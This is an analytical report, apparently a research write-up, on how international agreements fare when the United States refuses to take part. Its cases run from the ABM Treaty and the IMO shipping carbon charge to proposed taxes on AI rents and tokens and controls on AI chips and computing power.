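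In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against each other's nuclear missiles. President Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Because the treaty had only two parties, the US withdrawal ended it in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had never taken effect. This case is some evidence against the consent view, because the Senate had approved the 1972 treaty by 88 votes to 2 and Bush still ended it without a vote in Congress.

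**The carbon charge on shipping.** In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved the Net-Zero Framework. Ships that missed limits on the emissions from their fuel would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would help developing countries clean up their shipping. The American delegation walked out of the talks, according to Riviera's *Trump team threatens IMO climate framework saying aim is to defeat it*, and 63 states backed the plan without it. Few of the world's merchant ships fly the American flag, and ports can hold visiting ships of any flag to the IMO's pollution rules. Supporters could therefore have applied the charge to much of the world's fleet without American help.

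The United States tried to stop the International Maritime Organization from adopting a carbon-pricing framework for shipping. In August 2025 four cabinet members said the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" against countries that supported it, according to E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax*. By October the United States was also threatening to close its ports to supporters' ships and impose sanctions on officials, as Shakil and Baertlein reported for Reuters. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Another 21 countries abstained and eight stayed away, according to Lloyd's List. The motion would have failed if four of the countries that supported it had voted against it. Some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO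 meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

The IMO's procedures helped the opponents. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could overturn it afterwards by objecting in writing (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). The tonnage rule gives great weight to countries such as Liberia, which registers a very large fleet and opposed the plan. Delegates also argued over whether the rules should take effect automatically or only after governments had explicitly accepted them, according to Bureau Veritas.

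The plan came through a round of talks in September 2026 largely unchanged, despite an American push to weaken it, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But at the meeting that ended on 4 December, members dropped the planned vote and settled for a three-page outline of a different package. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a senior American shipping official had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from supporting states.

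The outline replaces two tiers of emissions limits with one, at least at first, and does not yet set the limits. It would also let companies invest in green shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) objects that a company could then earn a return for missing its target. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue could make later work harder (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). April's talks will start from the new text.

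Other powerful countries sided with the United States. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates opposed the charge for their own reasons, and China, which had openly favoured the framework, voted for the delay. American threats may have secured the last few votes, but the count doesn't show how many.

| Agreement | In force when the United States refused? | Where is it enforced? | Could others do without the United States? | Outcome |
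|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Yes, in dozens of countries | In each country that adopts it | Largely | Shrank |
| Pillar One | No | In market countries, with tax relief from others | No | Never started |
| Postal Union | Yes | By the postal service that delivers | Not for mail to and from America | Continued, with new fees |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | No | At members' borders | Yes | Shrank, then grew slightly |
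| Paris Agreement | Yes | By each country on itself | Yes, with less effect | Continued |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Yes | By each party on itself, with the other watching | No | Ended |
| Shipping charge | No | By flag states and ports | Probably, with enough large fleets | Stalled, and weaker |

Agreements already in force were somewhat harder to undo. Opponents of the shipping charge needed only a delay, whereas the United States had to persuade dozens of governments to stop applying tax rules they had already passed. But the missile treaty ended after 30 years in force, so age did not protect an agreement when one country's exit left the other without a partner.

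A different pattern seems to explain more. When the United States could get what it wanted by leaving, as with the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Paris Agreement, it left, and the others carried on if there were enough of them. Leaving would not have been enough with the minimum tax or the shipping charge, which would have applied to American companies anyway. It would also have been a poor solution in the postal case, since Americans would still have wanted to send and receive foreign mail. In those three cases the United States pressed the other members to change the rules, and it got much of what it asked for. The veto view therefore fits best when an agreement can affect countries that stay out, and the survival view when it can't. Seven cases are far too few to settle the matter.

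### What larger samples show

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted a little over 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawal is therefore an infrequent but ordinary part of international law. Treaties usually require notice, so that the other members have time to prepare. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements required longer. Finke also looked at eight well-known treaties and treaty families, including the Paris Agreement and the missile treaty, and found that none had specific criteria for when the whole agreement should end.

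In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas tested several explanations for why countries leave intergovernmental organisations, using data on 493 organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted away from those of the other members, and when other countries had already left. Nationalism at home, the popular explanation, was not the main driver. The link between earlier and later withdrawals is worrying for an agreement that loses its largest member, although the first American exit from the Paris Agreement did not lead other countries to leave.

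The same two political scientists later studied more than 500 international organisations and found no general relationship between a member's withdrawal and the organisation's death. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined 561 organisations that governments had founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Young organisations were especially vulnerable, and outside shocks such as wars were often the immediate cause of an organisation's death.

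An agreement can also survive on paper but achieve very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classed about 52% of the regional economic organisations she studied as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still held meetings but made little progress towards their goals.

These results mildly support the survival view, but they are a poor guide to the minimum tax. Most exits in the data involve countries much smaller than the United States, so an average effect near zero is compatible with a large effect when the biggest economy leaves. The withdrawal data also stop in the mid-2010s, before Trump's first term, so they omit his January 2026 order to withdraw the United States from 66 international organisations. The US exemption from the minimum tax would not count as an exit, because the United States never left the Inclusive Framework.

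### When an agreement enforces itself

The economist Scott Barrett argues that because no world government can compel countries to keep their promises, an international agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to keep. Such an agreement is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett worked this out for environmental treaties in a 1994 paper and developed it in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

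In a simple version of the model, ten identical countries can each cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it 2.5 and benefits each of the ten countries by 1. No country will cut alone, since it would pay 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
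| 10 | 7.5 | – |

Each member of a group of four gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other three still find it worthwhile to cut, and the leaver gets 3 without cutting, so it leaves. Every larger group, including all ten countries, breaks up for the same reason. Although all ten should cooperate, only a group of three stays together. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver drops from 0.5 to nothing.

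If a cut costs 9.5 instead, all ten countries must take part before any of them benefits. The full agreement is stable because any member that left would be worse off, but each country gains only 0.5 from it. Barrett's result is that agreements attract wide membership mainly when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern fairly well. Nearly every country joined, each could choose its own target, and the agreement survived the American exit partly because it required so little of anyone.

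Members can escape this trap by penalising countries that stay out. In the original example, a country that leaves a group of more than three always gains 1.5, because it saves the cost of 2.5 and loses a benefit of 1. A penalty of more than 1.5 on outsiders would therefore keep all ten countries in. Barrett's favourite case is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which banned members from trading those chemicals with countries outside it. The Trans-Pacific Partnership penalises outsiders more mildly, by denying them its lower tariffs.

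The minimum tax's backstop, the undertaxed profits rule, was supposed to penalize countries for staying out. Barrett adds that members must be willing to carry out such a penalty. The rule seemed to meet this condition very well because it raised revenue for the governments that applied it, but they gave up applying it to American groups after the United States threatened to retaliate. Unlike the outsider in the basic model, which only benefits from other countries' efforts, the United States can also punish them for making those efforts.

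In theory, a threshold like Pillar One's gives a country a reason to join, because the country cannot benefit from the agreement by staying out if the agreement cannot take effect without it. This works when the country wants the agreement to exist. Pillar One would have asked the United States to give up revenue, and American companies were its main target, so requiring US participation gave the United States an easy way to block the agreement for everyone else.

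### Agreements that nobody attempted

All this evidence is biased, because governments choose which agreements to attempt and presumably avoid many that they expect the United States to wreck. More cases of the same kind would not remove the bias. If Washington opposed ten possible agreements, for example, governments might quietly drop six and go ahead with the four that looked safest. If three of those survived, anyone studying the record would find that 75% of agreements survive American opposition, when the figure for all ten is 30%.

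Negotiators also weaken agreements in advance. In Paris in 2015, the American delegation insisted on a last-minute change from "shall" to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' emissions targets, because a binding obligation might have required the Senate's approval. The table lists the Paris Agreement as surviving the American withdrawal, but negotiators had already weakened it to suit the United States. Something similar may be true of the minimum tax, whose designers had borrowed from the American GILTI and made adoption optional.

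The bias can also run the other way. The well-known cases over-represent agreements that the United States fought hard, because quarrels make news, and they miss those it declined to join without much fuss. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, has been in force since 1994 without the United States, which follows most of its rules anyway.

A fairer sample would be drawn from proposals instead of treaties. It would include every measure that a government formally put forward at, for example, the IMO or the OECD, and record who objected and what happened to it. The shipping charge would be included even if it never takes effect. The sample would still miss ideas that finance ministers dropped under private pressure from Washington before formally proposing them.

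## International taxes on AI profits and use

The largest AI companies fall under the minimum tax like any other multinational, but no international agreement yet taxes AI specifically. Economists and campaigners have proposed several such taxes, most of them on AI rents, which are the profits above a normal return that a company earns because its models, chips or data are scarce or protected. If investors would have built a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 20%, the extra 12 percentage points are rent.

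In theory, a tax on rent doesn't discourage investment, because the investment would have gone ahead without the rent. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore expect such taxes to become more valuable if AI concentrates profits in a few companies. They also point out that rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk. A developer that earns 20% on one successful model may have lost money on three others, and a tax that doesn't account for those losses would discourage the next attempt.

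Governments have a second motive, which is to replace taxes on wages. If labour receives a share *s* of national output, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on work when the government taxes it, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that taxes on labour can raise at most this share of output:

*s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

With *ε* at 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%. If AI pushed that share down to 20%, the ceiling would be 18%.

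### Where companies book AI rents

Many of today's rents from AI may go to companies other than the developers. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to the reported accounts in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, which supplies computing power to OpenAI and owns part of it. A tax on OpenAI's profit would have raised nothing that year. For now, cloud companies and chip designers seem more likely to be earning rents, although a developer's early losses may also be an investment in rents it expects to earn later.

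Whichever company earns the rents, little of the tax goes to the countries where the customers are. Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Many large digital companies record their European sales in Ireland, so Mitikj and Stojkoski attribute the largest share of digital services tax payments to companies there.

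*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models what this could mean for a country like Britain that imports its AI. The British operation pays the foreign developer a licence fee and deducts it from its profit, so the rent leaves the country before corporation tax applies. In the model, the fee settles at about 13% of national output. If Britain doesn't tax it and the foreign owner spends it on British assets, the owner eventually holds about 70% of the country's capital. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent rather than estimating it, and the foreign stake falls to zero if the owner takes all the money home as goods. Whatever the size of the rent and however the owner spends it, a tax on local profit doesn't cover a fee that companies deduct from that profit.

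### The proposals

Windfall Trust, an organization that works on sharing the gains from AI, suggests building on the 2021 agreement by raising the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable corporate groups, perhaps to 25%. It would also let market countries tax up to half of a group's profit above a 10% margin, instead of the quarter in the Pillar One treaty. It roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least another $400 billion a year, but it based this on an OECD projection that the OECD has since lowered. Korinek and Lockwood mention a related idea, a windfall profits tax that applies once a company's returns pass a set threshold.

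Other proposals tax the use of AI. Models process text in units called tokens, often parts of words, and developers commonly charge by the token. Wossnig lists several American suggestions: the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo a 10% surcharge on token charges, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a 3% levy on model revenue. A tax on computing would instead charge for calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on data centres is a cruder version of this tax.

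The best-known fund proposals are national, so a Portuguese or Kenyan worker who lost a job to an American AI model would have no obvious claim on any of the funds. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of big AI companies, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also describes Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, which would use contributions from technology companies to support workers and infrastructure, and an American Equity Fund that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed.

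A windfall clause, a voluntary commitment by an AI company to share its wealth broadly, comes closer to a global fund and could include people in any country. No government has to approve it, but a foreign government would struggle to enforce it. Governments outside the United States can get a stake more simply by buying shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that public shareholdings in general insure governments against missing an unexpected boom. However, the share price already includes the rents that investors expect.

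### How the token tax would work

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for a token tax that any country could charge. A country would charge AI companies a percentage of what they bill customers there for tokens, wherever the model runs. Small companies would be exempt. Rates would vary by model family and language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one model or language than in another.

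The tax would apply only to final consumption, so it would cover a chatbot subscription that a person buys for personal use but not an AI service that one business sells to another. Irwin and colleagues take this limit from Korinek and Lockwood, who argue that taxing what businesses use in production distorts how they produce and discourages investment.

Companies could understate their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to check the figures in up to three stages:

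1. The cloud provider compares the company's reported token count with independent logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used standard amounts of this kind against tax evasion.
3. As a last resort, the company must show outside auditors how the model generated the tokens.

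Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so for now an audit would need the third. Companies will resist that stage because it exposes their trade secrets. A dishonest company could get around the simpler checks by, for example, splitting the same text into fewer tokens, secretly running a cheaper model or hiding the tokens a model uses while reasoning.

Much of this system may be unnecessary, because a tax authority can charge 10% of a bill if it knows the amount, as with any sales tax. The token count matters only if the tax is a fixed sum per token. The paper is not quite consistent about which kind of tax it proposes. One of its arguments for a token tax over a FLOP tax is that a developer that halves the computing needed for 1,000 tokens would still owe the same token tax. That is true of a fixed sum, but a 10% charge falls whenever the price falls.

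A fixed sum per token would be worse, because it would not fall with the price. The commentator Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig discusses, estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge set at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later.

Limiting the tax to final consumption also fits poorly with how companies sell AI. Consumers mostly use free versions or pay a flat monthly fee, while businesses and programmers more often pay by the token. The tax would therefore exempt many of the sales that companies already meter and apply to many that they don't.

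### One developer and €1 billion of sales

Suppose an American developer sells €1 billion of AI services a year in one European country and makes a 30% margin, or €300 million in profit. Consumers buy 40% of the services and businesses buy the rest. The developer sells through an Irish subsidiary and has no company or staff in the customers' country.

| Tax | Calculation | Collected by the customers' country |
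|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Top-up to 15% on profit reported there, which is zero | Nothing |
| Pillar One, had it taken effect | 25% tax on a quarter of the €200 million above a 10% margin | €12.5 million |
| 3% revenue levy | 3% × €1 billion | €30 million |
| 10% token tax | 10% × €400 million | €40 million |
| Value-added tax (VAT) at 20% | 20% × €400 million | €80 million |

The minimum tax raises nothing for the customers' country because the developer reports its profit in Ireland, which could collect up to €45 million. Increasing the minimum to 25% would only give Ireland more. The old undertaxed profits rule wouldn't have helped the customers' country either, since it divided the tax according to staff and tangible assets. The Pillar One figure is for a developer that is large enough for the treaty, has a worldwide profit margin of 30% and faces a local tax rate of 25%. Windfall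 Trust's larger share for market countries would double the figure to €25 million.

The token tax raises more than the revenue levy only if consumers account for more than 30% of sales. But businesses provide more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. With the same mix of customers, the token tax in the example would raise less than €20 million.

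The levy has the opposite weakness, because it taxes revenue without deducting the seller's costs. At a rate of 3%, it takes 10% of the developer's profit if the profit margin is 30% and 60% if the margin is 5%, and a company that makes a loss still has to pay. On OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025, a 3% levy would have come to about $390 million. The charge also accumulates when one taxed company buys from another. In a stylised travel example from the Tax Foundation, a 3% levy becomes a tax of roughly 39% on the companies' combined income.

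Most countries would need a new law to charge such a levy on AI. France's 3% tax covers online intermediaries and targeted advertising, so it would not apply to an ordinary AI subscription. The EU levy now under discussion apparently would not either.

VAT needs no such invention, because many countries had extended it to digital services from abroad by 2024. It reaches the same consumers as the token tax, businesses can usually reclaim it, and in the example it raises twice as much. Adding a 10% token tax would be much like charging 30% VAT on AI instead of 20%. Korinek and Lockwood recommend running token taxes through the VAT system. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) similarly prefer broad taxes in the customer's country to narrower ones that distort trade more. The drawback is that VAT applies to everything a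 consumer buys, so it does not single out AI rents.

### What an American refusal would leave

| Design | Who must consent | Who could collect if the US refused | Exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum tax | Members of the Inclusive Framework | Countries where companies report profit | Low for domestic top-up taxes, high for a backstop |
| More profit for market countries | The United States and other treaty partners | Nobody, under the treaty | High if countries act alone |
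| Token tax or revenue levy | The customers' country | The customers' country | High |
| Tax on computing | The country with the data centres | The same country, unless the computing moves | Uncertain |
| Global fund | AI companies or their home country | Nobody | Low while it is voluntary |
| VAT | The customers' country | The customers' country | Lower so far |

A higher minimum would give companies more reason to avoid the domestic top-up taxes. In the earlier example, a 15% top-up tax in a zero-tax country left an American group with no other foreign profit only $2.4 million worse off on $100 million of profit. A 25% tax would leave it $12.4 million worse off, giving it much more reason to move its patents to the Cayman Islands. Without the backstop, no other country could collect the difference. The United States could also block the increase within the Inclusive Framework.

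The United States could tax AI rents itself, which would take fewer votes than joining Pillar One. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. But the revenue would belong to the United States, so a market country that wanted a share would have to ask Congress for it or charge its own tax.

Some governments hope to get a share through the United Nations instead. In South Centre's *Cross-Border Services*, the tax specialist Radhakishan Rawal doubts that countries will ever finalise the Pillar One reallocation and looks to the UN tax convention for a solution. One possibility is for the customer's country to withhold tax from payments to foreign suppliers. In Wossnig's model, a 30% withholding tax on the licence fee limits foreign ownership more than any other single tax. But existing tax treaties cap such taxes,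 so a country would again need its partners' consent. American opposition has already begun. The Tax Foundation argues that discriminatory taxes on cross-border services would make the world, and perhaps the United States in particular, poorer.

A different problem with taxing computing is that companies can move it abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could have this effect, and a country without data centres has no computing to tax. In Wossnig's model, by contrast, a 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of national output whether all of the computing is in the country or only a fifth of it. Korinek and Lockwood regard computing hardware as ordinary capital, which they say governments should mostly avoid taxing for now because the tax would discourage investment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats hardware and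 AI software separately because taxes on the two have different effects.

### Would a coalition of the willing hold?

Irwin and colleagues anticipate the objection that the United States or China could use its power to block a token tax, and mention the American tariff threats over digital services taxes. They answer that regional "coalitions of the willing" could adopt the tax together, which "would be much harder to veto" than separate national taxes. As evidence, they cite the EU's data protection law and AI Act, which the EU adopted despite American opposition.

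Many countries joined the minimum tax voluntarily, but they still agreed not to apply its backstop to American multinationals. Five European countries kept their digital services taxes even though they had no common rate or joint defence. The number of countries taking part seems to have mattered less than how much each tax was worth and how much each country depended on the American market.

The European laws are also weaker precedents for a tax than they look, because the EU can pass data protection and AI rules over the objections of a few members, but a tax needs the approval of all 27. A smaller group of members can go ahead with a tax of its own. In 2013, 11 of them set out to tax financial transactions that way, but the tax has never taken effect.

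A token tax has one important advantage over the backstop. It applies to sales within the country that charges it, as do the taxes that survived American pressure. But American companies dominate the industry, so Trump's complaint about discriminatory taxes applies to a token tax at least as well as to the digital services taxes. Exempting companies with low revenue would spare local start-ups but strengthen the complaint. Customs duties on digital imports, which have been possible since a World Trade Organization moratorium lapsed in March 2026, would be even easier to call discriminatory, and no government has imposed any.

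By contrast, European countries have kept VAT, even though Trump included it among unfair trade practices in February 2025. They could hardly replace the revenue, and they charge the tax on local and foreign sellers alike.

Whether a country should keep a token tax also depends on how much the tax raises. Suppose the country in the example would lose €500 million to American tariffs. If the tax would raise €40 million from one developer, the country should keep it only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 8%. If the tax would raise €400 million from the whole industry, that threshold rises to 80%. So a token tax could probably last in a few large economies, with or without a coalition. Small countries that sell a lot to the United States and buy little AI would give it up first. Many of those countries have no AI companies, and Irwin and colleagues designed the tax partly for their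 benefit.

Collecting the tax would also depend on American companies more than the proposal implies. The audit relies on cloud providers, and the largest of these are American and may keep the relevant logs in the United States. A tax on the total bill would be easier for one country to enforce alone, because it can demand sales records from any company that wants to do business there.

### What the revenue estimates leave out

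Mitikj and Stojkoski calculate that a 3% digital services tax in every country they cover would raise $18.9 billion a year, almost seven times what such taxes raise now, and would reduce digital trade by $33 billion. Their calculation accounts for how customers and suppliers would respond to the tax, but not for how the US government would. Trump threatened a 100% tariff to prevent universal adoption, so the estimate is better read as what countries could raise if they all adopted the tax and kept it despite US pressure.

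Wossnig deliberately leaves retaliation out of the model and discusses it separately, concluding in June 2026 that American pressure has "largely worked". Wossnig counts Italy's promise of reform and a possible British concession as successes alongside the Canadian and Indian repeals, but Italy and Britain were both still charging their taxes in late November.

Wossnig also argues that the case for standing firm will strengthen as AI rents grow, because giving in will cost more each year. This is plausible, but the threat of US retaliation may grow too. If a country's hospitals and banks run on American models, the US might restrict access to those models as well as impose tariffs.

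### Who bears the cost

A company can pass a tax on to its customers. Mitikj and Stojkoski cite a study of Amazon, which raised its fees to sellers by about half the rate of the digital services taxes. The sellers then passed most of the increase on to their own customers. If the developer in the example did the same as Amazon with the token tax, its users would pay about €20 million of the €40 million. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could stop people who can barely afford AI from using it.

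The more of the tax that customers pay, the less of it comes from AI rents. If customers paid all of it, the country would only be taxing its own residents, and risking American tariffs to do it. But trade figures suggest that foreign suppliers do not abandon a market over such taxes. In the countries Mitikj and Stojkoski studied, digital imports were about 8% lower in the year a digital services tax began and 10% lower the next year, but they recovered the year after that.

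Developers can also change where they record a sale or a fee. In Wossnig's model, making this easier for an owner cuts the country's revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output, even though the owner cannot escape the tax by moving its servers. A levy therefore has to define a local sale by where the customer is, regardless of which subsidiary sends the invoice.

### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. A company that runs such an open-weight model on its own machines receives no token bill. Irwin and colleagues see this as a serious route to evasion and suggest monitoring advanced chips to find it. But a tax limited to final consumers would exempt a business's own use anyway. The larger gap is a start-up that runs an open-weight model and sells the public a flat subscription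 without billing for tokens, though VAT would cover the subscription.

Open models also reduce the rents themselves, because customers who can run a good model for the cost of the computing won't pay much more for a closed one. In Wossnig's model, full competition lowers the foreign share of the country's capital from about 69% towards zero. The country gains through lower prices and has no rent left to tax. Wossnig sees support for open models as a way to keep ownership at home without provoking retaliation.

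Supporting open models could draw a country into a dispute with the United States over security instead of tax. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and a US government commission described them in March 2026 as a deliberate attempt to undercut American providers, according to Wossnig. One investor estimated that about four in five of the start-ups it saw using open weights had built on a Chinese model.

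All the taxes on sales depend on people and businesses continuing to buy AI services. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant economy in which AI systems control most of the capital and reinvest what they produce instead of selling it to people. Consumption taxes would miss most of that wealth, so governments would have to tax the AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate is 1 − *β*, where *β* measures how much people value next year's consumption compared with this year's, so a *β* of 0.96 gives a rate of 4%. Only the countries where the capital or its legal owners were based could easily collect this tax, so market countries would lose their independent source of revenue when AI was producing most of the world's wealth.

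## Agreements that control AI chips and computing power

Compute governance means rules that steer AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and data centres. A country can tax the AI services its people buy, but it can restrict computing power only if the chips run in its territory, or if the chips or the machines that make them come from there. American companies design most of the chips and most of the computing power is in the United States, so an American refusal would damage a compute agreement more than it damaged the minimum tax.

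### Why regulators look to chips

Developers build AI systems from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, as *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out, and regulating software can conflict with free-speech law. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical goods that few companies can make. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), regulators can also detect large data centres, keep chips from particular buyers and count how many chips a company has.

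The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. In July 2026, more than 60 very large ones were operating or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Their combined capacity equals about 12 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a yardstick), or roughly 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. Rules that covered only these sites would reach the most likely places for a huge training run but miss most of the world's capacity.

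The most familiar tool is export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping chips or chipmaking machines to certain buyers. A government can also license large data centres on its own territory, with conditions such as good security and checks on customers.

A reporting threshold applies to the training run itself. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer using 100,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the old American one in about a month. Algorithms keep improving, so developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed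 threshold.

Location checks can show whether an exported chip has stayed where the buyer said it would. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets its reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another location. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss GPS trackers and a shared ledger of the chips used for certain kinds of training.

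Cloud companies could do much of the monitoring. Irwin and colleagues want them to audit token taxes, and note that these companies already record how much computing power customers use and whether they use it to train or run models.

| Instrument | Who would have to operate it | What Washington could do to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines | Lift its own controls and press allies to lift theirs |
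| Data-centre licences | The country with the data centre | Restrict chip exports to that country |
| Training reports | Countries where developers train or sell models | Refuse to share reports on training in America |
| Location checks | Chip designers, through their software | Forbid American designers to take part |
| Cloud monitoring | Cloud companies | Forbid American companies to share their records |

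### Who holds each stage of the supply chain

Irwin and colleagues, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, warn that the United States and China could veto AI taxes because the two countries contain "the vast majority of the AI supply chain". This overstates their share, since several essential stages are in other countries.

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three companies are American, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

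| Stage | Main suppliers | American influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Direct |
| Design software | Mostly American companies | Direct |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | American parts, and pressure on the Dutch government |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | American software, tools and customers |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | American tools and customers |

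The third column shows how Washington could restrict China's access to chips without anyone's consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that companies throughout the supply chain depend on American design software and would lose it if they broke the American rules. The researchers doubt that this dependence will last, because other countries may develop their own software.

Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of AI computing power and China about 10%, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

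Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though its data do not cover every owner. Part of this computing power is in data centres that the companies run in other countries.

### Withholding machines or chips from the United States

For computing power, the closest equivalent to the tax backstop would be for the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea to stop supplying the United States if it refused to join an agreement. None of them appears to have tried this.

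In theory, cutting off the supply of chips would give enormous leverage over the United States. World AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If American capacity were growing at that rate and the supply of chips stopped, after one year the country would have 30% (1 ÷ 3.3) of the capacity it would otherwise have had, and after two years 9%. But American companies would keep the chips they already own, so they could still run their current models and train new ones, with less computing power than they had planned.

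Taiwan could do this damage alone, because almost every leading chip comes from TSMC. The Netherlands would find it harder, because if ASML stopped shipping machines to American factories, American data centres would still get their chips from Taiwan. The Dutch would have to cut off TSMC as well, which would hurt every country that buys its chips, and even then TSMC could keep using the machines it has.

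Losing TSMC's American customers would severely harm Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, but TSMC still could not easily replace these customers because they own the chip designs. For example, TSMC cannot make Nvidia's chips for a European buyer without Nvidia's permission.

Washington could retaliate with tariffs, or by cutting off the American software and parts that TSMC and ASML need. It could also threaten to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on it, and from the Netherlands, which has it through NATO. Section 899 would have raised taxes on foreign investors, a small loss by comparison. Under the earlier bargaining model, Taiwan should act only if the agreement were worth more to it than the expected loss, and it is hard to imagine an AI agreement worth that much.

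China is better placed to withhold supplies because it doesn't rely on American protection. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce, and the United States suspended a new export rule for a year. The rule had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

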